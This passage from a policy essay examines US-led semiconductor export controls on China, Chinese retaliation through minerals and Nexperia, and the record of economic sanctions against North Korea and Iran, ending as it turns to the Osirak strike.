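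By early December 2026, the Dutch campaign had failed to keep the bill out of the defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it. Congress still had to pass the package. Toolmakers won one concession. They would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. If officials grant it freely, much of the servicing gap will stay open.

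### Whether threats hold the coalition together

Supporters of the MATCH Act think the United States has spent long enough trying to persuade its allies. Each time it tightened its controls, it gave allies time to follow, and Chinese chipmakers used that time to buy machines. American toolmakers also lost business to competitors whose governments moved more slowly, which gives the United States a strong incentive to relax its own controls. The Turkana in Mathew's study wanted to punish people who failed to punish others, and the act would apply the same principle to governments.

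A fixed deadline could also make the threat more believable. ChinaTalk notes that the executive branch had not substantively updated the chip controls since December 2024 and had considered relaxing them. A Dutch minister could reasonably expect such a government to keep postponing a confrontation. The act would take away most of the executive branch's freedom to delay.

Amuse on X objects to this loss of choice. Existing law directs the president to seek matching controls from allies as far as possible, so he can accept an imperfect offer or trade it for something else. The MATCH Act would require allied rules to have the same practical effect as the American ones. If the Dutch offered to stop servicing but continued some DUV sales, officials would still have to name them as non-compliant. The case for a deadline over discretion is stronger if the main problem is American hesitation and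 weaker if the allies would make useful offers without one.

Another worry is that threats will push allies to remove American content from their products, as has happened before. In 1999 the United States began to license commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, which kept them off Chinese rockets. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, then sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several. The company abandoned the product in 2013 after some of the parts turned out to be controlled American ones.

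ASML would find this much harder. It would need a new light source for its machines and, under the MATCH Act's definitions, would also have to avoid any chip made with American tools. A rule that broad leaves an ally little to gain from replacing a few parts. Over a decade or more, though, it makes a supply chain entirely outside American reach more valuable, and European and Chinese firms would both have reason to invest in one. ASML's finance chief has also argued that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines.

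The more immediate harm may be weaker cooperation. The United States relies on Dutch and Japanese officials to examine licence applications, inspect shipments and investigate front companies. Toshiba Machine deceived its own government, and Japan improved its enforcement because it accepted that the sale had been wrong. A government that sees a rule as foreign may enforce it half-heartedly. I think the record better supports using threats to close specific gaps, as with the two ASML models in 2023, than demanding that allies copy the American system within months.

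### American chip sales to China

The United States has made its demands on allies harder to defend by letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet earlier export limits, but it reversed itself that summer. In December 2025 it decided to allow case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200. It had also agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule extending controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies. Amuse on X presents that suspension as evidence that a negotiable rule can win concessions. An ally could equally conclude that Washington will trade away controls when it wants something from China, while asking others to keep theirs.

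A chip gives China a fixed amount of computing power, and the United States can stop selling more, whereas a lithography machine can produce chips for years. A government might therefore sensibly sell chips and withhold the machines. But the stated purpose of both controls is to limit China's advanced AI, and an American company that meets part of China's demand for chips weakens the case for the Dutch company ASML to give up revenue. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October 2026, though by then it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

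Congress has tried to deal with the inconsistency in the same defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation ahead of the H200. The United States would then also be giving up sales by law, but for a shorter guaranteed period than the five years expected of its allies under the House version of the MATCH Act.

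## What chip controls have cost China and how it has retaliated

China has far less AI computing power than the United States, and the chip controls are a large part of the reason. Chinese firms have made up some of the shortfall with stockpiled parts, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. The Chinese government has retaliated, chiefly by restricting exports of minerals that American and European manufacturers cannot easily get elsewhere.

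### Huawei's output and its limits

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. The Ascends are also much weaker. Epoch AI measures both companies' output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

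Part of the difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. Flaws occur more or less evenly across a silicon wafer, so a larger piece is more likely to contain one. This is probably why Huawei shrank each of the two main pieces in its newest Ascends from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of flaws, about 18 per cent of the larger Ascend pieces would work and about 35 per cent of the smaller ones.

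Memory is now the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while the Ascends needed at most 20,000. China makes very little high-bandwidth memory, however, and Huawei has had to find it elsewhere or do without. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Ascend chips | Source of memory |
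|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 |

Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on it took effect. Huawei had also evaded earlier controls by ordering chips from TSMC through an intermediary. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gives SemiAnalysis's count of more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon obtained from TSMC. China's AI chip output in 2025 and 2026 therefore overstates what it can make alone. Epoch AI expects the foreign memory to run out during 2026. It calculates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through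 2028 if it has only Chinese memory to use.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists believe were smuggled, discounts allegations that may be false and adds an allowance for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, although some of the same cases may appear in both.

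The estimate is still very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Authorities and reporters might detect anywhere from a tenth of the smuggling to most of it. A single disputed case also makes up about 40 per cent of the alleged diversions. In that case, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than inspectors found in its data centres. The Indian Express' *Nvidia's China loophole?* reports that Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and that no verifiable evidence supports the claims against it. Customs records are a separate clue to smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

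Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries, and until recently this looked legal. US officials had advised that selling computing time was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to serve this demand. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60 per cent, but how much it actually rents is unknown.

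On 19 November 2026 the United States issued a rule restricting large-scale rental of computing power. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. They must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, which smugglers use front companies to hide.

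Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is physically in China, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts rented capacity and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total. Google alone owns around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

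### What the controls can take credit for

Any claim about the controls' effect on China relies on a guess about what would have happened without them. That guess is easiest to make for computing power. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the normal price, so Chinese buyers evidently want more chips than they can get. Huawei designed one version of its newest chip around inferior memory because it could not get enough of the better kind.

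The controls explain only part of the gap. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in 2025, China restricted imports. Chinese AI companies also have less money to spend. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably own fewer chips even in an open market.

The loss becomes more serious over time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold each year. If China's supply only doubled each year, its share of new computing power would halve in about three years.

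It is much harder to show that the controls have slowed the development of Chinese models, though some developers complain of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. Developers have a motive to blame hardware when they fall behind, but DeepSeek's experience supports their complaints. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

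That episode shows a delay at one company, caused partly by immature software, but not the size of the effect across the industry. Developers short of chips can look for more efficient training methods, and chips they bought years ago remain useful, so a control may affect models only long after it takes effect. Some developers may also have trained strong Chinese models on chips the controls were meant to keep out, so those models do not prove that the controls failed. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reports an unverified claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, that traces in published models show four Chinese developers used banned Nvidia chips. If he is right, weak enforcement helped make those models possible, and they are poor evidence of how well China could manage without American chips.

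China's shift to domestic chips and chipmaking equipment has accelerated since 2022, but the country was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before then. CXMT, its largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by the end of 2028. Cambricon, a chip designer that competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity, is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In December 2025 the government told chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

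The results vary greatly by product. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require. In lithography, domestic production meets only about 1 per cent of China's needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and the government has had to grant Samsung and SK Hynix waivers from the equipment rule so that their Chinese plants can import foreign machines. China has been unable to buy the best lithography machines since 2019 and has not produced a substitute.

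### Two readings of the same record

Epoch AI makes the best case that the controls have worked. Without advanced lithography, SMIC cannot exceed the transistor density of a 5-nanometre-class process until at least the end of the decade. TSMC's density is about twice as high and keeps improving. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and will probably stay that far behind until 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as domestic firms could supply, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If China's memory production grew eighteenfold by 2030, Huawei would still make less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

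One argument that the controls sped up China's self-sufficiency is that they gave Huawei captive customers. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, so few would have put up with Huawei's software in an open market. These customers find faults in the software and help fix them, which is how Nvidia's own software became so good. Shortages also push Chinese engineers towards methods the controls do not cover. Huawei plans to stack layers of computing silicon, and China can still import most of the machines for bonding them. CSIS adds that the United States has leverage only while China needs its products, and each new restriction gives Chinese factories another reason to replace them.

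These arguments concern different periods and could both be right. Epoch AI's figures run mainly to 2030, and Huawei does not expect to use stacking in an Ascend chip until that year. A government that expects the most important AI advances before 2030 might reasonably accept a more independent Chinese industry afterwards, but one that expects a longer contest would be giving up future leverage for a temporary advantage. The forecasts also depend on enforcement. ChinaTalk cites experts who think that China's most advanced machines would stop within a year if foreign firms no longer serviced them, but it points out that the engineers who maintain them are mostly Chinese and would stay, so China would have more trouble getting replacement parts.

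### Minerals and a Chinese extraterritorial rule

China refines about 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in *Seltene Erden*, a German article for investors. The magnets go into electric motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military electronics. It began requiring export licences for those two metals in August 2023, and for antimony about a year later. In December 2024, a day after the United States widened its chip controls, China banned exports of all three to American buyers. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

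On 9 October 2025 China went further and copied the American method. Under one new rule, which resembled the American de minimis rule, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Another provision resembled the American foreign direct product rule and covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. A Dutch firm shipping a machine with Chinese magnets to Taiwan might have needed permission from both the Dutch and Chinese governments.

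Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States paused its new rule extending controls to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* reported that, according to the White House, China would also issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium and antimony. China had won the suspension of the new US rule by retaliating, but the main chip controls of October 2022 stayed in place.

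The truce now depends on short extensions. The suspension of the October rules runs out on 10 January 2027, along with the tariff truce. In late November China extended the separate suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, but only until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China still requires export licences and bans sales for American military use. It granted the extension even though it had threatened countermeasures over the new rule on rented chips. The day after the extension, Washington proposed tariffs of 20 per cent on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

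Mineral controls have the same weakness as chip controls, since they encourage customers to find other suppliers. In 2025 the United States needed about 48,000 tonnes of the main type of rare-earth magnet, and its factories made 300. Trump's claim that the country will catch up in rare earths within ten months is therefore hard to believe.

### Nexperia

China's costliest retaliation against an American ally involved Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on an American export blacklist, and the rule on majority-owned companies threatened to extend the restrictions to Nexperia. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block major decisions at the company, saying it wanted to stop production and technology from moving to China. A Dutch court then suspended the Chinese chief executive. CSIS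 attributes the intervention partly to American pressure.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers ran short of parts, and Honda shut down production in Mexico. In November the Dutch government suspended its order and China eased the export ban.

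Nexperia remained divided. In February 2026 the Dutch court kept Wingtech's shares under independent management during an investigation that could last until August 2029. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that the Chinese units stopped obeying headquarters and have been testing domestic wafer suppliers. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech for an amount that Wingtech puts at $2 billion. Wingtech had already sued Nexperia and three of its executives in China for helping to carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" by the Dutch government. Managers in allied countries now have to consider that obeying their own government may get them sued in China.

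### Pressure on the weakest member

Retaliation gives coalition members another reason to stop enforcing controls. Let v be what a member gains from denying the technology, c the sales it gives up and r its losses from retaliation. It has reason to keep enforcing while v ≥ c + r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three members have v − c of 60, 15 and 5. The target can give the third member reason to quit by inflicting losses slightly above 5, far less than the combined 80. If that member makes a machine no one else can make, the whole coalition fails when it quits. Chipmaking equipment is concentrated enough for three governments to control it, which also means China has only a few governments to pressure.

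The Netherlands fits this description in some respects. ASML earns a large share of its revenue in China, Dutch manufacturers need Chinese materials, and the EU leaves export licensing to national governments. CSIS notes that the Dutch and Japanese often tightened their controls discreetly to limit Chinese retaliation. A public American deadline, such as the one in the MATCH Act, would make discretion harder. The Dutch gave way over Nexperia but kept their controls on lithography machines. The dispute is therefore evidence that China can get a single measure reversed, but not that it can break the coalition.

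The other members can compensate the third member for its losses or threaten to penalize it for leaving. In the example, the first member could pay it 10 and still have 50 left. It could instead impose a penalty of 10 for leaving, which would also raise the retaliation the third member will tolerate from 5 to 15. But a member that stays only to avoid a penalty may be worse off than if it had never joined.

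## When economic sanctions stop a weapons programme

Economic sanctions cut off trade, investment or payments to make a government change its policy. They raise the penalty L by damaging the rest of the target's economy, whereas the nuclear suppliers and the chip coalition withhold the technology itself. Sanctions seem better at discouraging governments from starting a weapons programme than at making them end one.

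### How sanctions do their damage

A trade ban does little harm to the target if it can easily trade with someone else. In the 1980s Australia stopped selling uranium to France to protest French nuclear tests in the Pacific. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the price of uranium oxide fell by nearly half in 1984, and France replaced the lost supply for less than the Australian contract price. The Australian government paid the mining company $26 million for uranium meant for France.

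Financial sanctions are usually harder to evade, because lenders avoid a country that may soon run short of credit or charge it higher interest. Governments can also freeze money the target keeps abroad. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean funds, and banks elsewhere dropped their North Korean customers for fear that the Treasury would target them too.

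The United States can block payments between foreign companies because so much trade uses dollars. When an Asian refiner pays for oil in dollars, its bank and the seller's bank usually settle through accounts at banks in New York, which must obey American law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay almost $9 billion.

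Secondary sanctions go further by penalising a foreign firm for dealing with the target even if the deal involves no American person, product or payment. Suppose a European bank earns $20 million a year from Iranian customers and $2 billion from business that needs access to dollars. It should drop its Iranian customers if keeping them carries more than a 1 per cent chance of losing that access. Secondary sanctions are much less of a threat to a small refinery that never uses dollars.

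The EU responded with a blocking statute in 1996, after the US Congress threatened foreign firms that invested in Cuba, Iran or Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to obey listed American laws without the European Commission's permission. It also lets them sue for losses those laws cause and bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws. The EU added the renewed US sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018.

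The French oil company Total nevertheless left a large Iranian gas project that year, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. The statute can't make a company invest, and a company that leaves can often cite commercial reasons. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Telekom Deutschland, which had cancelled the phone contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch. It held that a company must justify such a cancellation if the evidence suggests it was obeying American law, but that judges must also weigh the losses it would suffer by disobeying. The statute therefore gives Iranian customers some protection but leaves most of the American threat intact.

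### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues assembled the best-known record of economic sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), which covers 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success, which about a third of the episodes achieved.

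An earlier edition had found 40 successes in 115 cases, which the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined. Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* reports that he accepted only five of the 40 as successes, or 4 per cent of all cases. He judged that force had settled 18 of the others, the target had not given way in eight, and six were trade disputes. Kimberly Elliott, one of the original researchers, replied that sanctions can contribute to a result even when force completes it. They disagree partly about which question to ask. Pape asked whether sanctions can replace war, but a coalition willing to use both may care more about whether sanctions help.

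Both counts depend heavily on judgement. *Economic Sanctions and US Power* (Elliott) warns that the cases differ widely and that models with a dozen economic and political variables still fit them poorly. The definition of success matters at least as much. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The success rate is 27 per cent if success requires the target to give in at least partly and unknown outcomes count as failures. It rises to 56 per cent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases with unknown outcomes are left out.

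These figures are weak evidence about weapons programmes. Almost half of the 1,412 cases were purely trade disputes, and a government will give up a tariff much more readily than a weapons programme. Another 71 were American threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court.

### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

If a government expects sanctions to hurt more than its policy is worth, it should give in when threatened. Sanctions are therefore imposed mainly on governments that have already decided they can bear them, so a study of only imposed sanctions will underestimate how effective sanctions are. Morgan and colleagues found that 262 of the 576 successes they counted under their broader definition came before any sanctions were imposed.

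Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, applies this reasoning to nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on nuclear programmes credible. He argues that sanctions since then have failed to halt programmes already under way, but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting new ones. The states that did start programmes were mostly isolated regimes with little American trade or protection to lose.

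Counting only imposed sanctions can greatly understate how many programmes a sanctions policy stops. Suppose 20 governments would start a weapons programme if nobody objected. Twelve depend on the sanctioning power and drop the idea when it threatens sanctions. The other eight go ahead and are sanctioned, and one later stops. A researcher who looks only at those eight finds one success, but the policy has stopped 13 of the 20 programmes.

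Nobody has a list of the governments that would have started a weapons programme without the threat of sanctions. Miller uses global data from 1950 to 2000 to test whether dependent states became less likely to pursue weapons once the threat was credible. He also studies South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States and had begun their programmes before Congress acted. Both yielded to American pressure. His evidence fits the argument, but his measure of dependence includes military protection as well as trade. A state with an American security guarantee has less need for a bomb and would risk losing the guarantee by building one, so the effect of economic sanctions alone is hard to isolate.

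The same argument casts doubt on Fuhrmann's finding that civilian nuclear help leads to weapons programmes. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

The deterrent Miller describes comes from one dominant power on which many states depend. A coalition could copy it only if its members together trade with and protect the likely outsiders, and if those outsiders believe all the members would act.

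### Whether more members help

Drezner's finding that improvised coalitions do worse than a single country is puzzling because larger coalitions inflicted more damage. In his data, sanctions cost the target about 1 per cent of its national product when one country acted alone and 3.6 per cent when cooperation was extensive. Targets still conceded less to the coalitions, as his account of backsliding would predict.

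The American grain embargo of 1980, a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, shows how quickly a coalition can break down. Eight days after President Carter announced it, the other main exporters promised not to replace the lost American sales. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and Canada then increased their own sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

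Drezner thinks international organisations help hold sanctions coalitions together in three ways. They can channel payments to wavering members, as they did for Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each member that the others are still taking part. An official mandate gives leaders an answer to critics at home. During the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993–94, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because Japanese parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents.

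Later evidence supports the claim about organisations better than the claim about size. Morgan and colleagues report that 51 per cent of multilateral sanctions succeeded, against 31 per cent of unilateral ones. In a table that Hufbauer published on Cato Unbound, a debate website, the United States succeeded in 11 of 54 cases from 1970 to 2014 when it acted alone and in 25 of 57 when it had partners. These are raw comparisons, and governments may find partners more easily when their demands are modest.

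In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) took 18 factors that earlier studies had linked to success and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target reliably made both threats and imposed sanctions more likely to succeed. Having several sanctioning countries made no consistent difference. New members therefore help a coalition mainly if they add to the damage or help keep other members from dropping out.

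It also matters which organisation imposes the sanctions. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) argues that small bodies such as the EU should secure their members' cooperation much better than the UN. A small body can watch its members more closely, but it leaves more countries outside to take over the trade its members give up.

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early found that American sanctions often failed because third states did profitable business with the target, and that many of these states were American allies. An ally has access to world markets and can expect Washington to forgive it. Dubai, for example, became a major trading centre for Iran while the United Arab Emirates relied on American protection. Other governments gave a target aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Secondary sanctions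 are better suited to stopping trade than aid, because the threat of losses can deter traders who want profit, but a government that wants the target to survive may accept those losses.

### North Korea

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, days after its first nuclear test. The early measures mainly covered weapons, sensitive technology and luxury goods. The Council greatly broadened the sanctions in 2016 and 2017. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. Every UN member had a legal duty to comply.

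The broader sanctions had a large effect for a time because China, which accounts for over 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade, enforced them. North Korean exports fell by about 90 per cent between 2016 and 2018. Kim Jong Un suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle facilities at the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for an end to the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump wanted more, and the talks failed.

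Kim's offer is evidence that the sanctions hurt, but they came late. North Korea had tested five bombs before the Council banned all its coal exports in August 2017. A government that already has a weapon can keep it while it bargains, and one that thinks the weapon prevents an invasion will demand very large concessions to give it up. China dislikes the programme but fears its neighbour's collapse more. It has been willing to make North Korea poorer but not to threaten the regime's survival, which limits L however many other countries take part.

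North Korea also found income that trade bans do not cover. UN investigators examined suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023 that brought in about $3 billion. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole another $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI.

Russia did more direct damage to the coalition. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed tighter sanctions, the first time the Council had openly split over punishing North Korea. Russia then began buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force, but the panel closed at the end of April.

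The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images to estimate that Russia supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of oil between March and November 2024, over twice the annual UN limit. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own team to monitor the sanctions. The team can publish evidence, but China and Russia do not recognise its authority.

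A coalition against North Korea needs China. Russia mattered much less while it had little use for North Korean goods, but its cooperation became essential when it needed ammunition. An unrelated war can therefore change which members a coalition needs. The UN's backing, which Drezner's theory would count as a strength, also gave one defector the power to shut down the coalition's main source of shared evidence.

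### Iran

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, and tightened them until 2010. The heaviest economic pressure came later from American and European law. A US law of December 2011 threatened penalties for foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, but exempted banks in countries that kept significantly cutting their purchases of Iranian oil. In 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and barred its companies from insuring the shipments, and the payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

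The exemptions kept large buyers such as China, India, Japan and South Korea in the sanctions effort without requiring them to stop buying Iranian oil at once. From 2013 the United States also required buyers to hold Iran's oil earnings in local accounts, which Iran could spend mainly on goods from the same country. This gave the buyers a captive customer for their exports, and so a reason to cooperate. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013, and its currency lost more than half its value.

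Iran signed an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. It accepted these main limits:

- It would enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent for 15 years, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for the same period.
- It would enrich with about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years, having installed about 19,000.

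American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

The agreement with Iran is one of the best cases for financial sanctions, and CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) describes how many officials saw it as proof that they work. But sanctions did not produce the agreement alone. Iran built most of its centrifuges while sanctions were tightening. The talks advanced after the United States accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment, and after Iranians elected a president who had promised to improve relations.

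President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The other parties stayed in the agreement, but their companies left Iran. Britain, France and Germany created a channel called INSTEX for trade without dollars, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. Iranian oil exports fell below half a million barrels a day at times in 2019 and 2020.

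The United States had shown that it could inflict severe losses against its allies' wishes, but no better agreement followed. Iran began to exceed the original agreement's limits in mid-2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. The threat of a penalty influences a government only if it expects to avoid the penalty by complying, and Iran had complied and lost the benefits anyway. A reviewer in a roundtable published by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, notes how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by the other party. Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful, for instance by offering government export credits and clarifying what business is legal. He also suggests lifting some non-nuclear sanctions if a nuclear bargain requires it. These steps would make relief worth more while it lasted, but they could not prevent a later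 president from withdrawing it.

Oil sales recovered as small independent Chinese refineries, which had little dollar business to lose, became Iran's main customers. By 2025 China was buying about nine-tenths of Iran's exports, well over a million barrels a day. Inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by mid-June that year, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

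The UN sanctions returned through snapback, a procedure negotiators had designed in 2015 to get round the veto. If a party to the agreement reported that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could then restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. North Korea's panel, by contrast, needed a new vote to survive, so a veto could end it.

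Britain, France and Germany started the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later. The three European governments and the United States say the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The EU restored its own measures within days.

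Iran, Russia and China reject this. They argue that the Europeans had broken their promises of economic relief and skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, and so had no right to use snapback. In October the three governments told the UN that the 2015 resolution had expired on schedule, ending its restrictions. The Europeans reply that they never left the agreement and gave the required notice. The United States, by contrast, had left two years before it tried to trigger snapback in 2020, and it failed because 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected its claim.

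Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions, but it could not make China stop its refineries buying Iranian oil or make Russia inspect cargo. European trade with Iran had already shrunk to a fraction of its level before 2012, so the coalition members most willing to enforce the sanctions had little trade left to cut. A coalition needs American control of dollar payments and, increasingly, Chinese cooperation on oil to punish Iran. It also needs the United States to keep sanctions lifted as a reward for compliance, since other governments could not persuade their own companies to trade with Iran after the United States reimposed its sanctions.

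## Preventive strikes from Osirak to Iran

Governments have sometimes bombed nuclear programmes that diplomacy, supply controls or sanctions had not stopped. These strikes are preventive, meaning they come before a threat is imminent. A single state with good intelligence and aircraft can carry them out without a coalition, and other states may suffer the consequences without having had a say in the decision.

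### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 Saddam Hussein, who later became Iraq's president, asked France to sell him a nuclear reactor. France, which helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group that same year, agreed. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, so the Group's rules did not prevent the sale. Israel nevertheless expected Iraq to use the reactor, which the French called Osirak, to make plutonium for a bomb.

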